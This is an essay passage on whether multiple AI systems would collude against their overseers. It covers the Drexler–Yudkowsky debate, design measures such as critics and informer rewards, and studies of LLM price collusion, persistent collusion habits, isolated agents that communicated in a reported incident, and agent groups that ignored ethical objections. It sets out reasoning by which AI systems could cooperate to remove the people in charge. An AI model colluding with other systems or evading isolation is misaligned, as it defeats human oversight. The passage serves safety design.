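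| Easier when | Harder when | How a designer could make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems need to take part | Many do | Use several planners and several critics |
| It works even if some systems refuse | One refusal ruins it | Let any critic expose a bad plan |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | These differ | Train critics to find faults in the planners' work |
| Any system can contact any other | Messages follow a few fixed routes | Connect only those that need each other's results |
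| They meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Each makes a single decision | Use fixed models that keep no memory between problems |
| They all know these facts | They don't | Give each system only the information its task needs |

Drexler argued against the view that very capable systems will always collude. He pointed out that one bad arrangement doesn't show that every arrangement is bad. He made the case again in 2025 in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he compares such systems to human organizations.

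Yudkowsky replied that it would be hubris to expect 20 systems much smarter than people to betray one another if they would all do better by cooperating. They might not even need to exchange messages, because each could work out how the others were likely to reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. People couldn't join the arrangement because they couldn't predict the systems well enough.

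Giving the systems different goals doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose two systems each want to control everything, and each values success at 1 and being switched off at 0. If they get rid of the people in charge and toss a coin for control, each has an expected value of 0.5, which is better than being switched off. This gives them a reason to cooperate unless each minds the other's victory as much as it values its own. Losing would then count as −1, and the coin toss would have an expected value of 0, no better than being switched off. Other participants objected that the systems might not trust each other to honour the toss, and that either might do better by siding with people.

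A reward for informers would make collusion riskier still. If each of 20 systems has a 5% chance of reporting a plot, and they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is only 36%. But copies of one model don't decide independently. If one copy stays silent, the others probably will too, so 20 copies may give little more protection than one.

Yudkowsky also objected that systems built to catch each other's deceptions must be good at thinking about deception. He preferred one system that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts reasoning about minds, although he expected that to fail as well. This design is in one respect more bounded than Drexler's. One researcher took a position between them. He or she accepted Drexler's case for large and carefully designed groups, but expected two extremely capable systems in an unrestricted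 debate to collude.

### Lessons from a price war

Economists can test part of Drexler's list with existing models, because sellers who keep prices high together are colluding even if they never discuss it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models set prices for competing sellers over many rounds. Patient agents were instructed to maximize their long-term profits, and short-sighted agents were instructed to care about immediate profit. No agent was told to cooperate.

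| Sellers | How far prices rose above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
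| Five patient agents | 3% |

The first row favors bounded services. As Drexler's argument predicts, an agent whose task ends soon gains nothing from an arrangement whose benefits come later. The results also support his claims about differing goals and knowledge. Having more sellers eventually helped, but three sellers raised prices more than two did, so adding one more system isn't necessarily safer.

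Using different models may not be enough to prevent collusion. With models of different sizes, the larger one set a high price and the smaller one followed. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs. A designer who wants independent critics should probably change the critics' goals and what they can see, not just their supplier.

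Memory also matters. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents that had learned to collude for a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the researchers told them it had. Replacing one agent didn't end the habit in the other, and while the reward was still available, the remaining agent began colluding again with newcomers, including other models. Completely wiping the agents' memory ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often didn't. A human organization can similarly keep a custom after everyone who started it has left. Drexler's design avoids this if the models keep no memory between problems, but a shared file of notes could let such habits persist.

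Keeping agents isolated is harder than designing them to be isolated. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated and that many had joined a common effort. About 700 of 1,200 agents joined, according to the figures in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026).

### Do well-behaved models behave worse together?

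Groups of models can reach results that their members wouldn't reach alone, even when they have nothing to gain. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had models try to agree on one of two words. Even models with no initial preference could form groups that usually settled on the same word. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a group that would normally settle on one opinion supported the opposite one if enough members held it at the start. This didn't happen with every model or every pair of opinions.

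In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a setup closer to a company, giving 12 business tasks to single agents and to groups of agents using the same model. In ten tasks, a consultancy had to propose how to meet a client's goal, such as increasing a bank's profits, in situations where real firms had got into trouble with regulators. In the other two, programmers built a news recommender whose most popular articles were often false, and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

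With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the groups did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. A language model graded the consultancy proposals from 1 to 7 against the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, but excluding refusals still left a gap of 2.27 points. Human raters also preferred the single agents' proposals on ethical grounds, giving them an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for the groups' proposals. In the sepsis task, the groups found the cheapest policies, but these missed the most patients.

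Records of the runs suggest how this happened. Managers split the work into narrow subtasks, and concerns they left out of the subtasks tended to disappear. An agent working on financial projections considered only the projections, whereas an agent working alone saw the whole plan and always discussed the ethics. Agents with broader roles did object, but others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the final proposal came from the agents that had gone along with the plan. This is close to Wentworth's selection of messages, except that here the warnings were the messages that got ignored. Reviewers didn't correct the problem. One programmer wrote a fairly balanced ranking method, then approved a colleague's plan that promoted as much misinformation as possible.

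In effect, the groups pursued profit with less restraint than any member would have shown alone, though no one had told them to be less restrained. But the researchers had assigned profit as the goal, and none of the tasks gave a group a chance to enlarge its own budget or avoid being switched off. The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's point about parts and wholes better than it supports fears that a group would seek power.

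The effect also varied between models. Claude Opus 4.5 cut the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task. OpenAI's models mostly showed no such gap, in one case because the single agents scored badly too. In the news task, both the single agents and the groups improved with Opus 4.5, but the groups remained just as far behind. Better members can therefore close the gap in some groups, but Shen and colleagues could identify those groups only by testing each group as a whole.
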